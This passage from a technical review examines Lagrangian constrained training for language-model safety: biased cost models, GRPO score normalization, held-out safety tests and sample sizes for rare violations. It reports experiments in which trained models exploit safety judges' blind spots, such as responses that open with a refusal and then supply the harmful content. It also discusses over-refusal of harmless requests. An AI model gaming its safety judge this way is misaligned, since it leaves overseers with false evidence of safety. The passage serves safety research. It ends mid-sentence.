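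Rare failures are also hard to measure. In a batch of 128 responses, the worst 5% are about six responses and the worst 1% are about one. If 1% of responses are unsafe, 28% of batches contain none, and a multiplier based on the violation rate falls after each of those batches. Narrow harm categories have the same problem. Averaging over several batches makes the estimate steadier, but the multiplier then reacts later. Liu and colleagues show that the error in their training gradients shrinks with more prompts per batch and more responses per prompt, both of which require more computation. They also know of no accepted rule for choosing what fraction of responses to count as the worst. Studies of energy systems, for example, often try values between 1% and 10%.

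*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) accounts for sampling error by training a model against a pessimistic cost limit, then testing the finished model against an upper confidence bound. But Chittepu and colleagues describe their guarantee as applying to expected cost, so a model could still pass if its safe answers offset its unsafe ones.

A model under strict limits may refuse too many harmless requests. Han found that instructing the untrained model to decline harmful requests reduced harmful responses to 5.0%, about as low as the best trained version. But the instructed model refused 25 of 100 harmless requests that looked risky, compared with 4 for the trained model. The difference was smaller on a broader set of 400 harmless requests, at 7.3% compared with at most 2%. Among the tail-based methods, the CVaR version of RAD scored lower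 on helpfulness than Safe RLHF. RePO's helpfulness scores rose slightly, but these are reward scores, which don't directly measure refusals of harmless requests.

A separate limit on refusals can correct excessive refusals during training. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes this for vectors that developers add to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. Strengthening refusals of harmful prompts at first caused too many refusals of benign ones, until a second multiplier rose and corrected this over about 150 steps. In the experiment by Hounie and colleagues, the pointwise limits led the model to refuse all the unsafe test prompts and lowered a standard instruction-following score by 5%, compared with 9% when average limits were used to reach the same refusal rate.

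A limit on refusals needs the same care as a limit on harm. If the limit applies to the average over all benign prompts, the model can refuse every benign question about one topic, such as medication doses, and still meet the limit by answering everything else.

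## Errors in the measured cost, and tests on held-out data

A multiplier keeps the measured cost at the limit, whether the software averages over all responses or only the worst ones. If the measurement is wrong, the true cost ends up above or below the limit. Suppose the meter in the worked example always reads 0.5 too low. The table shows dual ascent from λ = 3 with a step size of 0.5 and a limit of 1.

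| Step | λ | Measured cost | True cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.44 |
| 2 | 2.13 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 2.87 |
| 3 | 1.84 | 0.58 | 1.08 | 3.15 |
| 5 | 1.47 | 0.76 | 1.26 | 3.46 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 0.94 | 1.44 | 3.69 |
| end | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 3.75 |

The true cost passes the limit at step 3, when the meter reads 0.58, and λ keeps falling. This is drift toward the easy objective, but the log looks normal because the measured cost approaches the limit from below, λ settles and the reward rises. With an exact meter, the curves have the same shape and end at λ = 2 and a reward of 3.

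If the measured cost is too low by a constant b, the true cost settles at d + b. If b is 1 or more in this example, λ falls to zero and the limit has no effect. Missing a fixed fraction of the cost has a similar effect. If the measurement misses 20%, the true cost settles at d/0.8, which is 25% over the limit.

With a fixed coefficient, a constant error in the measured cost doesn't change the result of training, because the cost still rises just as steeply with x. At λ = 2 the model still ends at x = 1. In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) draw a related distinction between errors in estimated reward and errors in estimated cost. Reward errors may do little harm if better actions still score higher. But the multiplier update compares the estimated cost with an absolute limit, so even a small cost error can move λ in the wrong direction.

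### How training finds a cost model's mistakes

A cost model makes mistakes before any reinforcement learning starts. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) found the Safe RLHF cost model too sensitive to particular words. It scored a refusal as unsafe for describing social engineering as "dangerous and unethical". They warn that harmful responses without such words can pass. They also blame the training data. Five responses to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five safe or unsafe labels, so the comparisons can push a safe response's cost above zero, which marks it as unsafe, just because the other responses are safer. Their own cost model, trained on labels alone, agreed with human safety judgements about 92% of the time.

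Training against a cost model selects for errors that lower the score. Suppose ten responses all have a true cost of 0, and the cost model adds a normally distributed random error to each, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The lowest of the ten scores is about −1.5 on average, and the lowest of a hundred is about −2.5. A model that learns to prefer low scores will therefore favour responses whose cost is underestimated, even though the cost model's errors average out over all responses.

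The effect is larger when the responses whose cost is underestimated also earn a high reward. In the earlier example with two equally likely responses, the harmful one had a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, the refusal had zero for both, and λ = 3.39 kept harmful responses at the 20% limit. Now suppose the harmful response comes in two versions. The cost model recognizes the first, which initially makes up 90% of harmful responses, but gives the second a cost of 0. With the same KL penalty (β = 1), the best policies are as follows.

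| Policy | Refusal | Recognized harm | Missed harm | True harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| λ = 3.39 | 51% | 11% | 38% | 49% |
| λ = 2.73 | 46% | 20% | 34% | 54% |
| λ without bound | 58% | 0% | 42% | 42% |

At λ = 3.39 the measured cost is 0.11, well below the limit, so dual ascent lowers λ until recognized harm is back at 20%. The weight settles at 2.73, with 54% of responses harmful, more than before training. The cost model hasn't changed, but it now misses 63% of the harmful responses, up from 10%. A heavier penalty removes the recognized harm, but at least 42% of responses remain harmful however high λ goes.

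### Exploitation measured in experiments

The example is deliberately extreme, and the effects measured so far are smaller. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using the verdicts of Jev. Jev is a commercial model that returns the probability that a response is harmful. Before training, they tested it on 267 responses that people had labelled harmful. It confidently judged 30 of them harmless and never confidently flagged a harmless response, so all its confident errors made responses look safer than they were.

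During training, a separate safety classifier was used to count the harmful responses that Jev missed, meaning those it confidently judged harmless. These misses became rarer in all 11 runs where the reward on harmful prompts was one minus Jev's probability of harm, although the decrease was statistically clear in only seven. In the main run on the Llama model, they fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts. Other harmful responses mostly declined faster, so the misses usually became a larger share of the harmful responses that remained.

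The outcome was worse when training turned the same verdicts into a yes-or-no reward, with the full reward for any probability of harm below 50%. Missed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs, but the success rate of HarmBench attacks fell from 28.7% to 16.3% and 16.7%. A developer who looked only at the benchmark would therefore have accepted this reward. One difference is that a yes-or-no reward does not increase when the probability of harm falls from 49% to 1%.

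Lee and colleagues also replaced Jev with WildGuard, an open classifier. Missed harm did not change according to the first reference classifier, but according to a second one it rose in both runs, in one of them from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the responses that accounted for the rise began with a refusal and then gave the requested content. The first reference classifier labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe.

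Human review found that the classifiers behind these figures had overstated the missed harm seven- to ninefold. Two people reviewed 200 responses from the end of two Jev runs. Of the responses that Jev had confidently passed and the first reference classifier had flagged, only 13.3% were harmful by the reviewers' final labels. The reviewers often disagreed, so many of these responses were borderline. The review didn't cover the yes-or-no reward or WildGuard.

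These runs show that the form of the safety score can determine whether training increases the harm that a judge misses. None of them used a multiplier, so we can't tell from them how λ would have responded.

Choosing responses for their reward can have a similar effect without training. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) generated up to 256 responses to each of 714 prompts and returned the highest-reward response that passed a safety filter. A second classifier labeled 9.1% of the returned responses unsafe when one response was generated per prompt, and 13.4% when 256 were generated.

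They explain the increase mathematically. Suppose 1% of a model's responses are unsafe, pass the filter and have a higher reward than every safe response. The method returns an unsafe response 63% of the time when it chooses among 100 responses, and 99% of the time when it chooses among 500. A filter can thus be very accurate on average and still fail when the method chooses among many responses. But the result depends on which responses the reward model scores highly. With a different reward model and the same filter and responses, the share of unsafe responses returned when choosing among 256 fell to 6.8%.

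A more accurate judge may limit the damage. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained models against judges in 12 combinations and found that more accurate judges tended to be fooled less deeply, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The judges graded correctness, not safety, and with only 12 combinations the correlation could plausibly be between −0.94 and −0.14.

### Newer cost models and ensembles

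One remedy is to retrain the cost model on the responses that the language model has learned to give, as Dai and colleagues did between rounds of Safe RLHF. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested the idea on reward models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They trained a small language model for four rounds, using a much larger reward model in place of human judgement. In each round they collected new preferences between the latest model's responses, retrained the small reward model and optimized the language model against it.

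In the first round, the true score collapsed once the model was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large distances, but the gains faded after three rounds and a little exploitation remained after four. Training each new reward model on the preferences from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the language model from its original version each round was also safest, because models that continued from the previous round struggled to recover once they had exploited a reward model. Safe RLHF continued from the previous round's model, so its procedure may have the same weakness, though Wolf and colleagues didn't test cost models.

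Another remedy is to score each response with several models. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists three ways to combine reward models: take the average score, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. For costs, the cautious choices are to take the highest score or to add a multiple of the variance to the average. If four cost models score a response −1, −1, 0 and 2, the average is 0 and the maximum is 2. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the maximum when an agent chooses its actions, so that a single low estimate can't make a dangerous action look safe.

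Wolf and colleagues found that averaging small reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest one. With larger reward models, using either the average or the lowest score gave results close to those from pooling all the preferences.

An ensemble can't correct a mistake that all its members make. Llama Guard 3, another open classifier, missed 15 of the 30 harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed, and WildGuard missed 16. Lee and colleagues would have expected Llama Guard 3 to miss only about three if its errors were independent of Jev's. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which are more capable judges, caught only one of the ten confident misses that the human review had marked as harmful. These cases were difficult, since the two reviewers hadn't both called any of them harmful at first, but the shared misses still make agreement among judges weak evidence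 that a response is safe.

### Old data and rare events

Some reinforcement-learning algorithms need less new data because they learn from stored experience, much of which comes from earlier versions of the policy. A second network uses this experience to predict the future cost of each action. Its predictions also serve as training targets for other predictions, so errors can accumulate. For soft actor-critic with a Lagrange multiplier, Wu and colleagues compared the predictions with the costs in 100 test episodes. The predictions were far too low, and the robots exceeded their cost limits.

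Their solution trains several cost networks from different starting values and uses

average prediction + k × standard deviation of the predictions

in place of a single prediction. With k = 2 this removed the underestimation on both example tasks. The extra caution reduces reward, so Wu and colleagues combined the formula with an augmented Lagrangian, which keeps the policy steady near a good solution. The networks then see more data from that region and agree more closely, and the safety margin shrinks.

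The multiplier λ can be updated from measured costs instead of predicted ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) reports that errors in the predicted cost were enough to prevent agents from learning safe policies. Its method still used the predictions to train the policy, but updated λ from the actual cost of each training episode. A robot simulator provides this cost automatically, but the nearest equivalent for a language model is a human label, which is expensive.

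A moving average causes a milder version of the same delay. If each update keeps 90% of the old average and adds 10% of the new measurement, the average lags a steadily rising cost by nine updates. If the cost rises by 0.02 per update, the average is 0.18 too low.

Random errors that average to zero do less damage, because λ is a running total in which they tend to cancel. Rare, severe events are harder to handle. Suppose the limit on average cost is 0.05, and one response in 10,000 has a cost of 1,000 while the rest have a cost of 0. The true average is 0.1, twice the limit. Even after 80 batches of 128 responses, there is a 36% chance that no severe case has appeared, so a run of that length may end without λ ever rising.

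### Multipliers set on separate data

A model can also meet a limit on its training data and exceed it on new data, because training fits the model to the training examples. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) proposes updating the multipliers on separate validation data. The paper describes training as a game between two players. One player sets the model's parameters to minimize the weighted losses on the training data. The other sets the multipliers, raising the multiplier for any constraint that the model violates on the validation data.

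In ordinary dual ascent, one player minimizes the same function that the other maximizes. With two datasets, the players' functions differ and the usual theory no longer applies. Cotter and colleagues therefore give the main objective a weight too, require all the weights to add up to one, and have the second player follow a more demanding learning rule. The result is a random mixture of models from the training run, so the guarantee covers the mixture and not each model in it.

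The validation data affects the model only through the weights, so the model has little opportunity to memorize it. For m constraints and n validation examples, the difference between the violation on validation data and on new data is at most roughly proportional to

√(m × ln n / n)

This bound doesn't depend on the size of the model. For one limit on a violation rate, 10,000 validation examples and an optimization tolerance of 0.01, the exact formula gives a difference of at most 2.3 percentage points with 95% confidence. The proof covers two idealized algorithms. One calls a procedure that finds a nearly optimal model for any weights, and the other requires strongly convex losses, which neural networks don't have.

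In their experiments, Cotter and colleagues used simpler algorithms without these guarantees. They compared training the model and the weights on all the data with training the model on one half and the weights on the other. The table shows the results on test data for three of their four datasets. The first two have fairness constraints, and for these they deliberately used larger models than necessary so that the models would overfit.

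| Task | Largest violation, all data | Largest violation, split data | Errors, all data | Errors, split data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting reoffending | 0.038 | 0.004 | 35.3% | 37.8% |
| Predicting high income | 0.011 | 0.005 | 15.6% | 16.9% |
| Matching business records | 0.073 | 0.072 | 22.2% | 22.1% |

On the reoffending task, the model trained on all the data met its constraints on that data but violated them on new data. Splitting the data removed most of this violation, but the model then made more errors because it had only half as many examples to learn from. On the business records, the split made almost no difference.

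Separate prompts don't correct a biased cost model if it scores both sets. Cotter and colleagues also allow the players to use different measures of the same constraint, so the model can train on a convenient substitute while the weights respond to the quantity that matters. In the worked example, if the model trained on the biased meter and λ responded to the true cost, the run would end at λ = 2 with a cost of 1. In the example with missed harm, no λ could bring true harm down to 20%, so λ would keep rising, which would at least warn the developer.

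For a language model, this would mean updating λ from human labels on a regular sample of responses, while the cost model continues to guide training. The proofs wouldn't cover this, because they require that the substitute never be lower than the real quantity.

Other researchers have studied how well constrained training on a sample carries over to new data. The standard theory, probably approximately correct learning, guarantees that a model's loss is, with high probability, close to the lowest achievable. *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (Chamon and Ribeiro, 2020) extends this theory to problems with constraints, where the model must also come close to satisfying each constraint on new data. Its result for training with multipliers assumes convex losses. *The empirical duality gap of constrained statistical learning* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2020) bounds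 the difference between the solution found with multipliers on a sample and the solution of the true problem. *AL-CoLe* (2025) shows that with an augmented Lagrangian this difference can shrink toward zero as the sample grows, if the sample problem has no duality gap. These bounds account for sampling error but assume that each example's score is correct.

### Safety tests that can reject the model

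Seldonian algorithms, which Thomas and colleagues set out in 2019, add a final test that the trained model can fail. They have to satisfy

probability(the returned model meets the limit) ≥ 1 − δ

where the user chooses δ, for example 0.1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applies the idea to language models in four steps:

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a safety-test set.
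2. Train the model with a Lagrange multiplier, but add K standard deviations to the average cost before comparing it with the limit.
3. Generate responses to the safety-test prompts, score them with the cost model and calculate an upper bound on the expected cost.
4. Return the model if this bound is within the limit. Otherwise return no model and report "No Solution Found".

For m test responses with average cost c and standard deviation s, the upper bound in step 3 is

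c + t × s/√m

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.28 for a large sample and δ = 0.1. With the 4,000 test prompts used in one experiment, the bound is only 0.02 standard deviations above the average. The margin in training is much wider, because repeated training on the same prompts makes a model look safer there than it is. With batches of 128 responses, the paper's formula for K would add about half a standard deviation.

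The formula for the upper bound assumes that the average cost follows a normal distribution, which is nearly true for large samples. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) calls algorithms that rely on such approximations quasi-Seldonian. Hoeffding's inequality avoids this assumption, but it requires knowing the range of the costs and gives a looser bound. If costs range from −20 to 20 with a standard deviation of 5, the margin for 4,000 responses is 0.68 with Hoeffding's inequality, compared with 0.10 under the normal approximation.

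In a test with δ = 0.1, the method trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model 30 times on samples of 1,000 prompts. All 30 models passed the safety test and met the limit on a large separate dataset. Thirty successes are just enough to support the claim, since a method that failed 9.5% of the time would have a 5% chance of succeeding all 30 times.

A second experiment trained one larger model per limit, using 72,000 prompts. Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 on the average cost but not −9 or −12, while the high-confidence method met all five. The safety test may not be the reason, because the high-confidence method also uses a wider margin in training, which is effectively a stricter limit. Safe RLHF might also have met −9 if its target had been lower.

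The guarantee has several further limits:

- The same cost model scores the responses in training and in the test. In the worked example with the biased meter, a model with a true cost of 1.4 would pass, and more test data would only make the wrong number more precise.
- This cost model learned from comparisons alone, so its zero doesn't mark the boundary of safety.
- The guarantee covers one test. If a developer tests ten unsafe models on new prompts, each with a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 65%.
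- The proof treats "No Solution Found" as a safe outcome. If the developer then goes back to an earlier model, that model may be unsafe too.

The proof also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test. But users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection, and kinds of prompts that were rare in training may become common.

### Sample sizes for rare violations

A final test with reliable labels avoids the cost model's errors, but it needs a large sample to rule out rare violations. If a model violates the safety rules with probability p, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which is the 95% upper confidence limit on the violation rate when the test finds no violations.

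| Trials without a violation | Upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

To show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1%, a developer needs 299 trials with no violations, 473 with one or 628 with two. The developer has to choose the number of trials in advance, because adding trials until the result looks good makes the bound invalid. The trials must also be independent. Eight responses to one prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so 300 responses to 38 prompts are weaker evidence than one response to each of 300 prompts.

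If the judge misses 10% of violations, a bound of 1% has to rise to 1.1%. But a model trained against that judge may produce mainly the violations the judge misses. In the earlier example the miss rate rose to 63%, which would raise a 1% bound to 2.7%. People, or at least a judge not used in training, should therefore label the final test.

Even with perfect labels, the bound applies only to the distribution the test prompts came from. If 2% of those prompts concern self-harm, a test of 300 contains about six of them. Even if all six responses are safe, the violation rate on that topic could plausibly be as high as 39%, and the test gives no bound for kinds of attack it didn't include.

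## From coefficient to model update: scaling and normalization

A multiplier can respond to an accurate cost and still have too little effect on the model. Training code often divides, rescales or standardizes the scores before updating the model's parameters, so the safety term's actual weight can be far from the logged λ.

### Deliberate rescaling

Stooke and colleagues divide the whole objective by 1 + λ, because a large λ would otherwise change the model too much in a single step. The cost's weight is still λ times the reward's, so the division does no harm if it covers every term.

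Safe RLHF leaves the KL penalty out of the division, which caps the safety term. In the earlier example with two equally likely responses, λ = 3.39 kept harmful responses at the 20% limit. With the division, the cost's weight can't exceed 1, however high λ goes. At the same KL coefficient (β = 1), the harmful response therefore appears at least 27% of the time, so the model never meets the limit and λ rises indefinitely. Halving β lowers that minimum to 12%, which makes the limit reachable.

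With several constraints, Girgis and colleagues use a softmax to turn the multipliers and the reward's own weight into shares that add up to one. Suppose three constraints and the reward each have 25%. If the software raises one constraint's underlying value by 2, its share rises to 71% and the other three shares fall to about 10% each. The other two constraints lose more than half their weight although nothing about them has changed. Girgis and colleagues warn that one constraint that is impossible to satisfy could stall progress on the others.

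Stooke and colleagues also propose balancing the gradients. Their method multiplies the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's length to the cost gradient's length, so reward and cost push equally hard when λ = 1. In the worked example, the reward's slope at the limit (x = 1) is 2 and the cost's is 1, so the scaling changes the correct λ from 2 to 1. It stays 1 if the developer multiplies every reward by 10. In a Safety Gym task with rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10, the learning curves were nearly identical with gradient scaling and very different without it. Unlike GradNorm, the method still adjusts λ according to a cost limit. But when violations are rare, the cost gradient is short and noisy, and the scaling amplifies the noise.

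### How GRPO changes the weight

The popular method mentioned at the start is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt, often between 4 and 16, and standardizes their scores using the group's mean and standard deviation. Each response's standardized score serves as its advantage. The group's mean replaces PPO's second network, which saves memory and computation.

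When the code standardizes the sum of reward and penalty, the actual weight of the standardized cost is λ times the cost's standard deviation, divided by the standard deviation of the sum. The weight of the standardized reward is the reward's coefficient times its standard deviation, divided by the same standard deviation of the sum. The table applies these formulas to groups in which reward and cost are uncorrelated.

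| Reward spread | Cost spread | Cost weight, λ = 2 | Reward weight, λ = 2 | Cost weight, λ = 4 | Reward weight, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If all responses in a group earn the same reward, the cost gets full weight no matter how small λ is. The last row shows the reverse case, in which the cost drops out.

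Within one group, the division scales reward and cost by the same factor, so it preserves the trade-off that λ sets. It causes distortion between groups because every group ends up with the same overall spread, whether its responses differ in a serious violation or only slightly in style.

In Han's experiment, standardizing the scores cancelled the multiplier λ. Harmful and benign prompts formed separate groups, and the reward on a harmful prompt was one minus the probability p of harmful assistance. The penalty changes this score to 1 − (1 + λ)p, and standardizing it removes the factor 1 + λ. Over three runs, λ climbed to between 3.2 and 4.7, which would look like a steadily growing penalty on a plot, but the model gave harmful responses to 10.2% of new adversarial prompts, compared with 8.9% without a limit.

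Han then compared four ways of computing the advantage, with one run per table cell. The runs with a limit used a corrected scorer.

| What the software divides by | Harm, no limit | Harm, with limit |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the summed score in the group | 8.0% | 10.6% |
| Spread of the summed score in the batch | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Nothing | 13.3% | 7.1% |
| Spread of each score in the group, before summing | 8.0% | 5.0% |

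Dividing by the batch's spread didn't help much, because a larger λ increases that spread and so shrinks the updates on benign prompts instead of strengthening those on harmful ones. Without the division, λ had its intended effect, and the model moved half as far from the reference model as it did with separate standardization.

### Separate standardization with fixed weights

Separate standardization was originally a remedy for a problem with ordinary rewards. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proved that GRPO favours whichever reward varies most. For two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. Standardizing each reward first makes both correlations 0.71. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't solve the problem, because the reward that varies more still dominates the sum.

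Ichihara and colleagues trained small models to translate from English, with one score for accuracy and another for readability. In translation into Chinese, a Llama model learned to raise its readability score by not writing in Chinese. The share of outputs in the wrong language rose from 14.7% to 68.7% with GRPO and to 70.7% with GRPO without the division, but standardizing each score separately reduced it to 5.6%. Adding an explicit penalty for the wrong language brought the share to about 1% with all three methods. They caution that their method gives every objective equal weight, which can be a problem when one matters more, as with safety and style.

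In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) standardize each reward separately, combine the results using adjustable fixed weights, and then standardize the total over the whole batch. They argue that standardizing the sum of the raw rewards discards information. In a group of two responses, total rewards of 0 and 1 give the same advantages as 0 and 2, although the response with 2 has met two goals instead of one. In their experiments on a task that required calls to software tools in a set format, models trained without dividing by the standard deviation never produced the correct format in testing, compared with 76% for GRPO and 81% for GDPO.

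Even when rewards are standardized separately, a model can still improve on the easier objective first. Liu and colleagues rewarded a mathematics model for correct answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens. The length score reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell at first. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on hard problems by at most 1.3 percentage points.

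Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. Under GDPO, accuracy on the hard problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The equivalent for safety would be to reward helpfulness only when a response is safe.

### Constrained GRPO

Girgis and colleagues standardized reward and cost separately and used Lagrange multipliers to weight the costs. If the reward's weight is 1, a multiplier of 2 then makes one standard deviation of cost count twice as much as one of reward. In three settings, they compared this method with standardizing the sum.

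The simplest environment was a grid where an agent had to reach a goal, avoid lava and keep its battery charged, with a 1% limit on each kind of violation. When the software standardized the sum, violations dropped almost to zero early on and stayed there, although the multipliers were small. Learning was also less stable. In tests with fixed weights, even a weight of 0.01 on lava led to almost the fewest lava visits. The third row of the table of weights may explain this. The agent earned reward only at the goal, so in many groups the rewards were probably all equal and the cost got full weight. With separate standardization, violations rose toward the limit, which shows that standardizing the sum had made the safety term too strong.

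It had the opposite effect in NAVSIM, a driving benchmark. A 3-billion-parameter model took images as input and planned four seconds of driving at a time. Its main reward combined progress along the route with comfort, lane keeping and time to collision. Three constraints required it to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each in 99% of cases. The table shows results on real scenes, plus the overall score on synthetic scenes that start from a poor position.

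| Training | On drivable area | No at-fault collision | Progress | Overall, real | Overall, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.789 | 0.953 | 0.836 | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Equal fixed weights, sum standardized | 0.625 | 0.891 | 0.968 | 0.445 | 0.347 |
| Equal fixed weights, separate | 0.661 | 0.908 | 0.954 | 0.490 | 0.370 |
| Multiplied score as reward | 0.800 | 0.897 | 0.944 | 0.612 | 0.381 |
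| Multipliers, sum standardized | 0.887 | 0.955 | 0.868 | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Multipliers, separate | 0.928 | 0.957 | 0.796 | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.891 | 0.986 | 0.721 | 0.737 | 0.536 |

With equal fixed weights, the model got better at progress, the easier goal, and left the drivable area more often than before training. A hand-tuned weight of 80% on the drivable area didn't prevent this. Drivable-area compliance was 0.643 when the sum was standardized and 0.765 when the terms were standardized separately, both below the starting model's score.

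With multipliers and a standardized sum, the drivable-area multiplier rose almost to its maximum of 1 and the main reward's weight fell almost to zero. Compliance still stayed below the target throughout training, while progress kept increasing. The last row of the table of weights gives a possible explanation. When all 16 planned routes in a scene comply, or all violate, their costs are equal and standardization restores the main reward to full weight, so training drifts toward the easy objective even with λ near its maximum. Standardizing the reward and costs separately keeps the reward's weight near zero in those groups. With this change, drivable-area compliance improved within about 1,000 steps, but at 0.928 it also missed the 0.99 target.

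PPO-Lagrangian, which uses PPO with multipliers, avoided more collisions than GRPO and had the best overall score on the synthetic scenes. However, it made less progress and needed a second 3-billion-parameter model to predict rewards and costs. GRPO uses less computation, but this may make it somewhat less safe.

A single violation reduces the multiplied score to zero. Training with this score as the reward left the model with a lower overall score than it had at the start. Girgis and colleagues blame sparse feedback, because a plan that breaks one rule earns no more than a plan that breaks all of them. Liu and colleagues' conditional reward avoids this problem by also rewarding correctness separately.

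Girgis and colleagues also trained models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reward favoured short answers, while constraints required correct answers in a set format. The task tests whether multipliers can protect a harder objective from an easier one, although it isn't a safety task. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Average length (tokens) | Correct |
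|---|---|---|
| GDPO, fixed weights | 127 | 0.768 |
| Multipliers, sum standardized | 120 | 0.731 |
| Multipliers, separate | 257 | 0.887 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 328 | 0.891 |

Multipliers with a standardized sum did worse than fixed weights, so adding a multiplier to ordinary GRPO gave no protection here. PPO-Lagrangian was slightly more accurate than the separate version at this size, but much less accurate at 1.5 billion parameters (0.604 against 0.712) and 3 billion (0.642 against 0.802). The 7-billion-parameter model met its 95% correctness target on the training problems but not on new ones.

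*SafeDojo* (2026) uses the same combination of multipliers and separate standardization to train a robot arm inside a video simulation. Its rate of collision-free success was 8.25 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method, but the comparison didn't isolate the effect of the standardization.

### Groups without a violation

No form of standardization can produce a safety signal from a group whose responses all have the same cost. If the model violates the rules in 1% of responses, the chance that a group of eight contains no violation is 0.99⁸, or about 92%. In a batch of 64 such groups, only about five carry a safety signal. If the limit is 0.5%, λ rises, but the increase has no effect on the other roughly 59 groups.

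In theory, dividing by the group's standard deviation helps with rare violations. For yes-or-no scores, *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives a total training signal proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the rate of one outcome. Without the division, the signal is proportional to p(1 − p). Dividing therefore gives a prompt with a 1% violation rate 20% as much signal as a prompt with a 50% rate, compared with 4% without the division. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) notes that this result holds for large groups. With groups of eight, dividing raises the figure from 4% to only about 6%, so most of the benefit disappears.

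Standardization also hides how severe a violation is. If one response in eight has a positive cost and the rest have zero cost, its standardized cost is 2.65, whether the original cost was 0.1 or 10.

Increasing the group size helps only gradually. With 64 responses per prompt, 53% of groups would still contain no violation. Another option is to choose prompts on which the model's behaviour varies. Han started with 598 harmful prompts and kept the 130 for which four sampled responses included both harmful and harmless ones. This makes training more efficient but removes any prompts that the model always answers unsafely, which may be the most important ones.

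When every response in a group is unsafe, the software can add a penalty after standardization, so that subtracting the mean doesn't remove it. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) does this for a simulated hybrid vehicle that must finish each trip with its battery near a target charge. The penalty's weight grows whenever too few trips meet the target. On average, 75.4% of trips met the target, compared with 27.4% for PPO-Lagrangian. The method also kept an ordinary multiplier, and removing either the penalty or the multiplier made the results worse.

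### Penalties that are usually zero

Standardizing reward and cost separately can amplify differences that don't matter. Suppose λ = 2 and a group has two responses, one with a reward of 10 and a cost of 0.1, the other with zero for both. Under the original objective, the first scores 9.8 and the second scores 0. After separate standardization, the first has an advantage of 1 − 2 = −1 and the second has −1 + 2 = +1. If the cost of 0.1 is only noise in the cost model, training makes the better response less likely. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) rejects separate standardization for this reason, and Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't exactly preserve the original objective.

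The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run where this happened. The model transcribes documents, and its reward has 34 components, including penalties that are zero unless something goes wrong. Standardizing each component gave these penalties as much influence as the scores they were meant to protect. The model learned to avoid the formatting penalty by removing all formatting, and its overall score fell.

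A common remedy is to put a floor under the standard deviation, so that tiny differences stay small. With a floor of 0.5 on the cost's standard deviation, the first response in the example would have an advantage of +0.8. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* keeps the summed score and applies a floor to its standard deviation in some groups. OCRia's developers also tried exempting the rarely active penalties from standardization, but tested this only on stored responses. A floor also weakens the signal from small but real differences in harm, which is a drawback for safety.

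OCRia's developers also used a rule that cuts the weight of a set of scores by up to 70% when those scores stop differing between responses to the same page. This makes sense when the model has mastered the skill being scored. But safety scores also stop differing when every response is unsafe, and the rule would then weaken the penalty when it is needed. The developers can exempt a set of scores from the rule if the model is not improving on them.

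### Logging the safety term's share

A training log should therefore include the safety gradient's share of the update as well as λ. After all scaling and standardization, the advantage is still a sum of a reward part and a cost part. The software can compute the gradient from each part separately, on a sample of batches to save time, and record

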